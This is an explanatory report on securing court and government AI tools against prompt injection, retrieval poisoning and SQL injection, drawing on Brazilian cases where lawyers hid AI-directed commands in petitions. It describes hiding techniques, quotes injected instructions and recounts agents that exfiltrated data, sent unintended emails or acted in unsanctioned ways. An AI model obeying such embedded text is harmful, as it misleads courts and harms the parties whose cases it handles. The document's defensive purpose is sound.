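# Securing legal and government AI systems against prompt injection, data poisoning and SQL injection

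## How an AI case-management tool handles documents, searches and databases

Courts, law firms and public agencies rely on case-management systems to store their case records, documents, deadlines and access rights. Some now connect these systems to a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text by predicting what comes next. Staff use it to summarise filings, search the law, draft letters and look up records. Much of the text the model processes comes from outside the office. Any text that reaches a tool from someone other than its operator or an authorised user is called untrusted content, even if the sender is honest.

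An attacker can use untrusted content to alter the instructions the model follows (prompt injection), the sources it relies on (data poisoning), or the commands that reach the database (SQL injection). Each attack depends on the route that text takes through the system.

### One PDF in a tenancy tribunal

This example uses an invented tribunal that settles disputes between landlords and tenants, but its software is ordinary. Parties upload documents through a public portal, and a text-extraction program converts each document to plain text. A retrieval index makes the statutes and the tribunal's past decisions searchable. A case database holds names, addresses, hearing dates, payments and staff notes. A language model summarises the parties' documents and drafts the tribunal's letters, and a clerk must approve every draft before it goes out.

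A tenant has applied for the return of a £1,200 deposit. The landlord wants to keep it and uploads a nine-page PDF containing the tenancy agreement, an inventory, photographs and a cleaner's invoice.

The landlord types a name, a case number and a short description of the file into the portal. The portal puts these straight into a command that creates a new entry in the case database, so the typed fields are a risk even if the PDF is harmless. Untrusted content has entered through both the fields and the file before the model has done anything.

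The extraction program then opens the PDF. Most PDFs have a text layer, the machine-readable characters stored in the file, which may differ from what the page shows. The program copies those characters whatever their colour or size, so it also picks up hidden text, which a program can read but a person normally cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. If the landlord has sent a scan with no text layer, the program infers the characters from the image. The model receives the extracted text, which may differ from what the clerk sees on the page.

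Next, the system assembles a prompt, the complete text that it gives to the model. The prompt begins with the tribunal's instructions, for example to summarise the landlord's case neutrally and list the evidence. The landlord's nine pages follow, so the same text contains both the tribunal's instructions and the words of a party to the dispute.

A useful summary also needs the law on deposits. The tribunal's tool uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it first searches a document collection and the model then answers from the passages found. In a common design, software splits each document in the index into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. Those passages are added to the prompt, so anyone who wrote one of them has text in the prompt.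 Statutes from an official publisher pose little risk, but past decisions often quote the parties at length, and an index that includes legal blogs or old filings contains text by people nobody at the tribunal has vetted.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend retrieval as a way to reduce a model's invented answers. They also warn that outside sources such as web search add text to the prompt and so open a route for attack. The guidance covers agentic AI, meaning systems in which a model plans steps and takes actions through other software. The tribunal's assistant is a modest example, since it runs searches and database lookups without asking the clerk first.

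One of those lookups checks whether the landlord has other cases pending. The tool takes the landlord's company name from the PDF and places it in a database search, so text from the upload again reaches a database command, this time by a route that the portal's checks do not cover. The returned records add more untrusted content to the prompt, because they include descriptions and messages that parties typed in earlier cases.

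The model then writes a summary and a draft letter for the clerk to read. The clerk would notice a letter awarding the landlord three times the deposit, but could easily miss a summary that omits the date on the cleaner's invoice, which is two months before the tenant moved out. The summary is meant to save the clerk from reading the nine pages, and nothing in it would look unusual. Once the clerk approves, the system saves the summary in the database. After the hearing, it adds the tribunal's decision to the index, so a search in someone else's case a year later can return any of the landlord's text that the decision quotes.

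### What each attack changes

Prompt injection is text written so that a language model takes it as an instruction. Security researchers call it indirect when it arrives inside a document that the model reads on someone's behalf, such as the landlord's PDF. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attack as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, slipping malicious instructions into the conversation. In the tribunal, the PDF might contain a line telling the model to leave out the invoice's date. That would change the model's task but leave the law in the index and the records in the database unchanged.

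Data poisoning corrupts what the model draws on. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker places documents in a retrieval index so that questions the attacker has chosen get false or biased answers. If someone plants a fabricated decision on cleaning costs in the tribunal's index, the model can follow its instructions and still misstate the law. Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when someone adds documents to the data used to train a model so that it later misbehaves. In its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) uses "data poisoning" only for training data. A tribunal that rents a finished model has no control over that data but does choose what goes into its index, so a threat list that copied the Irish definition would omit poisoning of the index, the part the tribunal controls.

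A planted document can poison the index if it contains false law, and it can serve as a prompt injection delivered through search if it contains instructions for the model. NCSC-IE gives EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, as an example of injection by retrieval. The attacker sent the target an email containing instructions, which took effect when Copilot retrieved the email to answer one of the user's questions. The user did not have to click on anything. Copilot gathered private information from earlier chats and sent it to the attacker's servers. Security engineers call this transfer of confidential data out of a system to an attacker exfiltration.

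In SQL injection, an attacker enters text that a program wrongly passes to its database as part of a command in SQL, the standard database language. If the portal pastes the landlord's description of the file directly into a command, certain punctuation can end the description early, and the database will treat what follows as part of the command. The attacker might obtain every tenant's address or move a hearing date, even if the language model is not involved.

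An attacker can use a database flaw to change a model's instructions if they are stored in the database. Sheehan and Solwa (2026), in *Prompt injection*, an article for the law firm ENS, describe how Codewall, a security start-up, reportedly broke into a consulting firm's internal AI platform in under two hours. Its software used SQL injection and weaknesses in the platform's programming interfaces. It could read and overwrite material including 95 system prompts, the standing instructions that govern how a model answers. Sheehan and Solwa present the episode as a prompt injection incident, but by their account Codewall got in through a type of database flaw that long predates language models. An attacker who rewrote the system prompts this way would have changed the answers every user received.

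### Why legal work is an unusual setting

A tribunal has to accept the landlord's PDF because each side has a right to submit documents and have somebody consider them, whereas most organisations can keep hostile senders out by quarantining email from strangers or refusing attachments. A hostile landlord is also unusually well informed for an attacker, knowing which office will process the file, roughly what the software will do with it and which outcome would be worth £1,200.

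Legal writing also makes injected instructions harder to spot. Ordinary filings contain requests to disregard an earlier letter, to treat one document as superseding another, or to find for the party who is writing, so a filter that looks for commands will find them on nearly every page. An attacker does not have to hide the injected text either. It can sit in visible prose, in quoted correspondence or in a file's metadata, according to an article in LLRX, an online journal for legal professionals. The tribunal therefore has to determine where advocacy addressed to the decision-maker ends and an instruction addressed to the software begins, a problem that seldom arises with a shop's customer-service bot.

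The records are confidential as well. A tenancy file may contain bank statements, medical letters and the new address of someone who has fled a violent partner, and the model that reads the landlord's upload may be able to query all of it. Lawyers also have professional duties beyond data-protection law. LLRX argues that a lawyer whose AI agent forwarded a client's privileged letters could not shift the blame to the software. Key questions would include whether the lawyer had weighed the risk, limited the agent's authority and monitored what it did. This is a prediction about how courts and disciplinary bodies will apply existing supervision rules, which were written without autonomous software in mind.

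Errors in legal work also tend to end up in official decisions. According to Sheehan and Solwa, an injected instruction could make a document review leave out key evidence, produce a false timeline, or miss a privileged communication, so that a party hands its lawyer's advice to the other side and possibly loses the right to keep related material secret. In the tribunal, a tenant could lose a deposit or a home because nobody compared a faulty summary with its source. An appeal may correct the decision, but only if someone notices the error.

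The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, representing five governments in all, tell organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give it broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data. Read literally, this advice rules out an assistant that could change hearing dates or send letters by itself. It is less clear whether it rules out an assistant that only drafts text for a clerk to check, because the assistant's actions are small but it reads some of the most sensitive material a public body holds.

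### Why SQL injection has a dependable fix and prompt injection has none

In both prompt injection and SQL injection, someone supplies data and a machine treats it as an instruction. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025. David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, warned in it that many security professionals with web application experience assume the two problems are alike, and that defences built on this assumption can fail.

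A SQL database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. Programmers can enforce this distinction with a parameterised query, a database command whose structure is fixed in advance so that user input can only fill in values. The engine determines the command before it processes the landlord's description, so it treats anything the landlord typed as data.

A language model offers no such slot. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it calculates a probability for the next one given all the tokens so far:

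P(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token n)

If the tribunal's instructions take up tokens 1 to 400 and the landlord's PDF takes up tokens 401 to 6,000, the model's calculation runs over the whole sequence, and nothing in it restricts instructions to the first 400 tokens. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter's request and the hidden text both affect the output in the same way, by making some continuations more likely than others.

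Developers can try to separate instructions from data by wrapping a document in labels that identify it as data, training the model to give priority to the operator's instructions, or running a separate model or filter that flags likely prompt injections. These measures make attacks less likely to work. But the labels are themselves tokens, and the model only learned in training to follow them, so the right wording may override that training. David C describes all these approaches as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. This is a judgement about current models, not a proof, and a future design might keep instructions and data in separate channels.

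David C suggests thinking of the model instead as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a user with low privileges tricks into acting for them. The tribunal's assistant is an example because it can read files that the landlord may not, and the landlord writes part of its prompt. Programmers can usually fix a classic confused deputy. If they cannot fix this one, the harm it could do while confused depends on ordinary software limits around the model, which no prompt wording can override. David C adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

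Parameterised queries dependably prevent SQL injection, but only in systems that use them. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, and by David C's account the attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few of the sites had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of breaches to produce better default settings. In the Codewall episode, the flaws reportedly went unnoticed for more than two years, which suggests that the problem has not been fully fixed. David C worries that organisations are again adding a vulnerable technology to everything at once, and that prompt injection has no fix equivalent to the parameterised query.

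### OpenAI's admission and what followed

On 22 December 2025, two weeks after the NCSC's warning, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about Atlas, its web browser in which an AI agent can click and type for the user. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the attack makes deterministic security guarantees challenging. A deterministic guarantee, such as a parameterised query gives, would mean that a given defence always holds.

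The statement accompanied an experiment in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success over many attempts, to train a language model to attack the browser agent. The attacking model could propose an injection, run it against a simulated copy of the agent, read a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection before committing to it. In one attack it found, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply while a malicious email is in the inbox. The agent reads the email during the task, treats its contents as authoritative and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. The tribunal faces the same threat from a malicious document in a case file that its tool is asked to summarize.

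OpenAI used the discovered attacks to train a more resistant version of the agent, and it expects this cycle to keep reducing the risk. However, a search for attacks cannot show that no weaknesses remain. OpenAI's admission deserves more weight than its optimism, because a company has little to gain from telling customers that a flaw in its product is permanent.

The Decoder, a technology news site, called the comparison with scams and social engineering misleading. One difference certainly matters to public bodies. Copies of one model in fifty tribunals are likely to share the same weakness until somebody updates them, whereas two clerks who receive the same fraudulent letter may react differently, and one may warn the other.

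In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), OpenAI reported that the most effective real attacks had come to resemble social engineering more than blunt commands. It cited an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that looked like a routine follow-up on a staff restructuring and claimed that the assistant was already authorised to submit an employee's details to an outside system. The attack worked half the time in testing. OpenAI wrote that filters placed in front of a model do not usually catch attacks this developed, because recognising them amounts to recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. To decide whether a landlord's document is misleading, a tribunal needs a hearing with evidence from both sides, but an input filter has only the document.

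Models have improved since then. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported low failure rates when testers typed the attack into the chat and higher ones when it came through tools and external content. The external-content results are the relevant ones for a case-management tool, because its attackers send documents. In September 2026, OpenAI said its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sets of results come from OpenAI's own tests.

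The official position has hardly changed. The agencies behind the five-country guidance wrote in May 2026 that strong controls on inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks to these systems. In June, a researcher from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes widely used rankings of software risks, told a London conference that prompt injection remained unresolved (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). On 20 August, the NCSC issued interim advice after several incidents in which AI models had acted in unsanctioned or unintended ways. It told organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards and said formal guidance would follow, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

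A defence's small failure rate matters more as the number of attacks grows. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. LLRX gives the example of a defence that stops 9,999 attacks in 10,000. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent. A defence that stops 99 in 100 reaches the same figure after a hundred attempts. Assuming independence favours the defender, because an attacker who finds wording that works will use it again. However, n counts only hostile documents, and nobody knows how many of those courts receive. OWASP's latest list still ranks prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models, but Coker (2026) notes in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that there have been few incidents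 so far.

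## Hidden instructions in petitions to Brazilian courts

Brazilian courts have begun to find petitions with hidden instructions in their files and to punish the lawyers who signed them. The country's judges have a strong reason to use software, since about 19,000 of them face 83 million pending cases, or nearly 4,400 each, according to Veja's *Justiça*. By 2025, 60 per cent of Brazilian courts used some form of AI, according to La Nación's *Cómo un mensaje oculto en una demanda intentó engañar a una IA*. The National Council of Justice, which supervises the courts' administration, allows AI only as an aid and requires a person to review what it produces. A lawyer who hides an instruction in a petition is counting on that person to trust the AI's summary.

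### The Parauapebas ruling

On 12 May 2026, Judge Luis Carlos de Araujo Santos Júnior fined two lawyers for prompt injection in case number 0001062-55.2025.5.08.0130. Their client, who had driven machines and tractors on a farm near Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará, had sued his employer in 2025 for R$842,500.87, including overtime and hazard pay. The employer never filed a defence, and the judge awarded the man part of his claim in the same ruling. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin, who chairs the AI commission of the Mato Grosso state bar, calls this the first public precedent in Brazil for punishing lawyers over the technique.

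The lawyers' petition contained a sentence in white capital letters on a white page. It was addressed to "artificial intelligence", with the first word misspelled, and instructed the software to contest the petition superficially and not challenge the documents, regardless of any other command it received. Whoever wrote it evidently expected the software to have instructions from somebody else and tried to override them.

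The court used Galileu, a generative AI system that the regional labour court of Rio Grande do Sul developed and the labour courts' national council adopted for the whole country. Judges and staff use it to analyse filings and prepare drafts, according to Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*. Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content, according to the ruling as reported in TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*. The judge then changed the colour of the text to make the sentence visible, according to Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026).

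None of these three reports explains what triggered the alert. Galileu may compare the colour of the text with that of the page, or detect wording that looks like a command. Anyone copying the defence needs to know which, because a colour check would catch white text whatever its wording but miss a command in ordinary black type. A wording check could catch that command, but with many false alarms.

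Sagin instead credits the discovery to the judge, who noticed formal anomalies while analysing the petition. He also says the belief that Brazilian courts automatically filter out hidden commands is generally false, at least according to the public documentation. The press accounts draw on the ruling and agree with one another, so the alert probably came first and the judge's inspection confirmed it. Sagin's doubt about other courts' systems still stands, because one alert in Parauapebas is not evidence that other courts' software has a filter.

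### Whose software the instruction addressed

In Brazilian procedure, the defendant, not the judge, files a written defence (the *contestação*) to contest a petition and dispute any of the claimant's documents. Read literally, the hidden sentence suits a chatbot that the employer's lawyer has asked to draft a defence. It fits poorly with Galileu, which helps a court analyse filings and draft its own documents.

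In a joint note, the two lawyers denied any intention to manipulate judicial decisions and said that the command concerned the written defence, which lawyers prepare, according to O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*. They described the command as an attempt to "protect the client from AI itself".

The judge found an unmistakable intention to manipulate any AI system the opposing party or the court might use, so that it would produce a superficial defence or a compromised draft judgment. TNOnline also reports his explanation that such a command is meant to make the software read the petition superficially and not question the documents. That could weaken a court's summary as much as a defence brief.

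The wording supports the lawyers' account of the intended target, but not their assertion that they acted in good faith. A secret order to weaken the other side's defence uses AI to protect the client from a competent opponent. The judge's reading is stronger as an explanation of the risk than as proof of the lawyers' intent. Someone who hides text in a filing cannot choose which program will read it, and a model told to be superficial may apply that instruction to whatever task it is doing. The employer never answered the claim, so Galileu is the only AI tool known to have processed the sentence.

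In hidden text from other courts, the requested action can indicate whose AI system was the target. *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) describes a petition against a bank in São Paulo with white text instructing any "AI agent" that read it to grant free legal aid, grant any urgent order the claimant had requested and summon the defendant. Only a court can do those things, so the text was plainly aimed at a court's system. In Ibirité, in the state of Minas Gerais, hidden text in a lawyer's appeal against another bank instructed a chatbot to favour the claimant whenever someone asked it for a summary. The target there is less clear, because either side or the court might want a summary.

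The bank's law firm found and reported the Ibirité text, which ran through all 20 pages of the appeal. A judge fined the lawyer R$8,100 on 29 May. The bank's lawyers had good reason to inspect the document closely, but a court that receives thousands of filings cannot give each one that attention. The case is also a warning to law firms, because their drafting tools may lack the kind of filter that the judge said Galileu has.

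### The fine, the bar and the appeal

Article 77 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge impose a fine of up to 20 per cent of a claim's value for an attack on the dignity of justice. Santos Júnior set the fine at 10 per cent, or R$84,250.08, which the two lawyers must pay jointly to the federal government. He did not fine their client, reasoning that only lawyers draft petitions and that claimants have neither the technical knowledge nor direct access to the drafting. He also notified the Pará section of the Brazilian bar association and the regional labour court's disciplinary office.

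The judge treated the offence as complete once the lawyers had filed the document. On this view, as Sagin explains, it makes no difference whether the judge used AI, whether a model followed the instruction or whether anyone suffered harm. Courts therefore avoid a difficult proof, and this ruling did not have to establish whether the hidden instruction would have changed anything that Galileu or a commercial chatbot wrote. The judge found no concrete harm in this case.

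The judge's decision to fine the lawyers directly looks more open to challenge on appeal. Paragraph 6 of the same article generally exempts lawyers from these fines and leaves their discipline to the bar. He reasoned that the exemption protects a lawyer's independence in representing a client, and that it does not cover a lawyer who sabotages the judicial system. Sagin considers this reasoning legally sound, but an appeal court could still hold that the paragraph contains no such exception.

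Both lawyers said they would appeal, and no ruling on an appeal has come to light. A related dispute in the state of Paraíba gives a slight indication of how an appeal might go. A court in Sousa fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800 over suspected manipulation of AI, and in June 2026 the appeal judge Onaldo Queiroga refused to suspend the penalties, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). He was ruling on an urgent request, so the full appeal may end differently.

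Within days, in mid-May, the Pará bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days and sent the case to its ethics tribunal. One of them then said in a separate statement that she was a former partner of the other, worked only on civil and social security matters and had not seen the file before the ruling. Veja reports that she got her suspension reversed because she had not acted in the case, while her former partner continued to deny the accusations.

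The person who signs a petition must answer for it, but someone else may have typed the hidden line. The São Paulo firm told BBC News Brasil that it was investigating where the text had come from, because many people worked on its filings. With a case-management system that records who changed each document and when, a firm could trace such text in minutes, provided that it drafts inside the system and keeps earlier versions of its templates.

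A court in the United States has cited the Parauapebas case, according to *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* (Sofia, 2026).

### What the Superior Tribunal de Justiça claims for STJ Logos

The Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ) is Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional questions of federal law. On 20 May 2026, eight days after the Parauapebas ruling, its president, Herman Benjamin, ordered a police inquiry and an internal administrative procedure after the court's technicians found hidden commands in petitions. According to Jovem Pan's *STJ abre investigação para apurar uso de prompts de IA*, the commands were meant to make the court's AI ignore the screening for basic admission requirements. A court with a heavy caseload has the most reason to rely on software at that stage, and an appeal that wrongly passes gets a hearing it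 should not have.

Benjamin said that STJ Logos, the court's in-house generative AI system, already contained "specific commands" that stop such tricks from working. The court added that the system's security layers had neutralised the attempts and that it would record them in the case files from then on, according to Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026).

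The phrase "specific commands" suggests a defensive prompt, an instruction telling the model to ignore commands found in the documents it reads. If that is what the court meant, the protection is just more text in the same prompt as the attack, and the NCSC's objection to relying on such text applies. The "layers" are harder to assess. Sagin warns about the word in connection with LexIA, the Mato Grosso state court's AI system, which its technicians also say they built in layers. Lawyers took this to mean protection, but Sagin writes that, according to the public documentation, the layers are parts of the software's architecture, such as the web interface, the hosting and the data store, and none of them separates visible from invisible text. The STJ's claim is stronger than the one about LexIA because it explicitly mentions security layers, but the statement doesn't explain what each layer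 does.

The court could easily test the claim. Its staff could run each affected petition through STJ Logos several times as filed and several times without the hidden text, then compare the drafts. The repeated runs are necessary because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If drafts from the two versions differed no more than drafts from the same version, the hidden text had no measurable effect. Benjamin cites no such comparison in his published remarks. He may be right about the petitions that the technicians found, but the court is vouching for its own product.

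In the same week, a group of lawyers from Brasília also visited the offices of four STJ judges to report 11 cases with signs of hidden commands, according to GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026). The STJ had already decided these cases, which were criminal cases from São Paulo, Mato Grosso do Sul, Minas Gerais and the Federal District. The hidden text may not have influenced any of the decisions. But the court was only then starting to log attempts in the case files, so the parties could not have checked there whether anyone had noticed the text before judgment.

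### The first cases at the Supreme Federal Court

The Supreme Federal Court (STF), which decides constitutional questions, announced its first detection of hidden instructions in September 2026. A tool built by the court's information technology department to identify malicious interference flagged a filing in a case before Justice Cristiano Zanin, according to Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026). The case concerned a Black public servant whom the prosecution service of Minas Gerais had appointed under a racial quota. The state's courts had annulled her appointment, ruling that the post belonged to the general list of candidates.

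Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reports that his newspaper checked the filing and found the hidden text in two identical passages. Under a heading about strong arguments for hearing and granting the appeal, the lawyer argued his case in more than 400 words and suggested the outcome he wanted. Most of this was advocacy that he could have included in visible black text. A filter that looks for explicit commands to an AI might have missed it, but a tool that compares the text in the file with the text visible on the page can detect the concealment without interpreting what the text means.

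The lawyer admitted hiding the argument, took personal responsibility and said his client knew nothing about it. He said he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not examined his point. His admission makes this the clearest of the Brazilian cases on intent. The case provides no evidence about whether the hidden argument had any effect, since Zanin said he does not use AI to analyse cases, and the argument may never have reached a model that was drafting anything.

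Zanin voted for a fine of two minimum wages, or R$3,242, and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted with him. Zanin also had the court inform the bar and the federal prosecution service. Macia reported the votes on 25 September, the day the online session opened, and no final result has been found. If the fine stands, it will be about one twenty-sixth of the fine in Parauapebas. The hidden text in Zanin's case was longer, and its author confessed. Santos Júnior based the Parauapebas fine on the value of the claim, so under his approach a lawyer would pay far more for the same hidden sentence in a large case than in a small one.

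A second STF case followed within a week. On 1 October Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 over a filing for a man accused in connection with the riots of 8 January 2023 in Brasília (Maia, 2026, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*). The court's security system had found a short hidden order in the header to deny all of GPT's commands. The court's technical staff classified it as a possible attempt to get around security mechanisms or override a model's instructions (Bernardes, 2026, *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto para influenciar IA do STF*). Moraes wrote that inserting hidden commands to influence judicial decisions or evade AI models was evidently an attack on the dignity of justice.

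The technicians' caution seems justified. The command contains no request for a favourable summary or a particular result, and a model that obeyed it might just have refused to work. Moraes also ordered the immediate execution of a non-prosecution agreement that prosecutors had already signed in the case, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto em petição ao STF* (2026). It is hard to see how the hidden line could have helped the client further. It might have been a clumsy attack or a leftover from an attempt to keep chatbots away from a document. Detection software can establish that a document contains hidden text, but proving intent requires other evidence, such as the confession in Zanin's case.

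### A precautionary suspension in Rondônia

In June 2026 the bar in the western state of Rondônia suspended a lawyer while it investigated him for suspected prompt injection, after a judge found hidden commands in one of his petitions. According to Rondônia Dinâmica (2026), the bar president's office acted on its own initiative before the court's formal notice arrived, citing the seriousness of the facts in the published decision and the wide public reaction. The bar's state council still had to ratify the suspension.

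Rondônia's state court had prepared for such filings earlier than most, issuing a technical note on hidden commands in 2025. The suspension adds little to the evidence about the attack, because the bar relied on the judge's account and had not yet completed its own inquiry. It also risks punishing a lawyer who was not involved. In Pará, the bar also suspended two lawyers before completing an inquiry, and one later showed that she had not worked on the case.

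### Forty confirmed filings among six million

*STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reports the STJ's count, which became public on 11 November 2026. The court scanned almost six million filings, its software flagged 116, and staff confirmed hidden commands in 40, or about one in 150,000 of those scanned. Luis Felipe Salomão, an STJ judge, said that all the systems involved in the court's daily work have barriers against this kind of fraud.

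About a third of the flags were correct. The 76 false ones created little work, since people had only 116 documents to check out of six million. The STJ could therefore use a much more sensitive scanner, which might find hidden text that the present settings miss. If it flagged one filing in every thousand, people would have to inspect about 6,000 documents, which would be burdensome but feasible for a national court.

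The important unknown is how many affected filings the scanner misses. If it finds a share *r* of all filings with hidden commands, the true total is 40 divided by *r*, or 80 if it finds half of them and 400 if it finds a tenth. The court can't calculate *r* from the 40 confirmed cases, because nobody knows how many of the millions of filings that the software passed also contain hidden commands. It could measure *r* by planting test documents with text hidden in various ways and counting how many the scanner catches.

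The Brasília lawyers' list offers another route. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic applies to two separate searches for hidden text:

estimated total = (found by first search × found by second search) ÷ found by both

If each of the lawyers' 11 cases contains one affected filing and all 11 filings are among the court's 40, the estimated total is 40. If only two are, it rises to 220. The method assumes that the searches were independent and that every hidden command was equally easy to find. Both assumptions are probably false, since two searches for white text will find the same crude attempts and miss the same careful ones. The estimate would therefore be more of a minimum than a best guess. The court would also have to confirm the lawyers' 11 cases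 first.

The number of hostile filings matters even if STJ Logos is as robust as Benjamin says. If a defence stops 99 in 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in three with 40 hostile filings and 98 per cent with 400.

These figures cover only concealed text. They exclude instructions written in visible prose, which a reader might take for advocacy. Late detection also distorts the record. The São Paulo petition dates from 2025, but the court did not find its white text until May 2026. The court attributed the discovery to "adequate and supervised" use of its own AI tools, but those tools or their predecessors had been available to read the petition for months.

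Codex, the National Council of Justice's archive of court records, held about 3.6 billion documents from some 144 million cases by 2023. It stores them as plain text, which makes a white sentence indistinguishable from the black ones around it. Sagin expects Codex to help later audits expose old attempts easily, but the loss of formatting can make them hard to find. An auditor who searched the archive for phrases such as "artificial intelligence" might find the Parauapebas command, but would probably overlook the 400 words of argument in Zanin's case, and would need the original PDFs to see that anyone had hidden them. The council built the archive partly to train and run the courts' AI models, so a hidden passage that nobody catches on arrival can reach those models later as an ordinary part of the petition.

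## The defensive prompts and filters Brazilian courts recommend

On 5 May 2026, a week before the Parauapebas ruling, the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais judiciary (CIJMG), which advises the state's judges, issued a warning about hidden instructions. Rondônia's state court (TJRO) had published a note, *Segurança de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial no contexto judiciário*, in November 2025. A federal appeals court and the National Council of Justice (CNJ) have also issued guidance. Much of the advice relies on defensive prompts, so its value depends on how reliably a model ignores commands in a text it has to read.

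### Technical Note 19/2026

CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), known as Technical Note 19/2026, distinguishes careless use of AI from deliberate manipulation. A lawyer who cites a precedent that a chatbot invented is negligent, because anyone taking part in a case must check what they submit. The centre recommends penalizing the lawyer for bad-faith litigation and reporting them to the bar. Hiding a command in a petition is deliberate, so judges can add the fine for an attack on the dignity of justice and inform prosecutors, since the conduct may also be procedural fraud under Article 347 of the Penal Code.

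This distinction does not account for a lawyer who unknowingly files hidden text, as the São Paulo firm may have done. The text could come from a colleague's template or an outside expert's report, for example.

The centre lists a wider range of hiding places than the Brazilian cases have involved so far. Hidden text can match the colour of the page, be tiny or transparent, or sit underneath another element. Commands can also be hidden with zero-width characters or right-to-left text, spelled out by the first letters of successive paragraphs, or placed in a file's metadata or in comments in web code. An instruction can even be in plain view in a caption, a bibliography or the final pages of a long document, where few people look.

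To limit the damage, CIJMG tells judges to use AI only for tasks such as summarising, extracting information and structured research, and never to weigh evidence or decide the merits. It also offers a defensive prompt they can copy, which tells the model to accept only the operator's instructions and disregard any command from the parties, hidden or open, about how to draft the decision. If the model finds an injection, it must print an alert above its draft with the names and taxpayer numbers of the party and the lawyer, the location and full text of the command, and whether it obeyed.

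The model cannot reliably provide the statement that the last item requires, because it generates that statement in the same way as the rest of its answer and has no separate record of what influenced the draft. A model that followed a hidden command might print no alert.

### The eleven rules of PSPIJ

TRF5, the federal appeals court for part of Brazil's north-east, wrote a much longer defensive prompt called PSPIJ, Portuguese initials for "security protocol against prompt injection for legal use". The intelligence centre of the Acre state courts (CIJAC) adopted it in July 2026, together with the Minas Gerais note, in *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG nº 19/2026* (2026). Users paste the prompt into a new chat with an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot, wait for the assistant to reply with a fixed confirmation, and then supply the case documents.

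Rules 1 and 2 establish an instruction hierarchy in which only the messages the user writes in the chat count as instructions. Petitions, expert reports, images and search results are data, even if a passage is presented as coming from the court, the CNJ or the user. The model also has to identify each document. Users can help by wrapping documents in labelled tags, which TRF5 considers the safest method. Otherwise the model relies on the standard headings of PJe, an electronic case system, or on the document's own description of itself.

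A party can imitate both tags and headings. If a petition contains the tag that marks the end of a document, the words after it may look like part of the user's message. Punctuation can end a text field early in a similar way in SQL injection. Software could make this harder by generating a random tag for each session, but the tags in PSPIJ are fixed and public.

Under Rule 3, the model looks for signs of an attack: stock phrases from known attacks, orders addressed to an AI, false claims of authority, requests to reveal its instructions, invisible or lookalike characters, and suspicious legal citations. The model usually works from extracted text, which does not preserve the colour or size of the type, so it would have had little reason to flag the hidden argument in the case before Justice Zanin. A prompt pasted into a chat cannot add a comparison between this text and the page image.

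Under rule 4, the model's response depends on how serious the sign of an attack is. If the sign is less serious, the model puts a warning at the top of its answer and continues with the task, treating the suspect passage as data. If the sign is serious, such as a command to decide the case a certain way or leave out the other side's arguments, the model must withhold the draft until the user types a confirmation. This is probably the most useful rule, because a person has to look at the problem before there is a finished draft to approve, but it works only if the model detects the attack.

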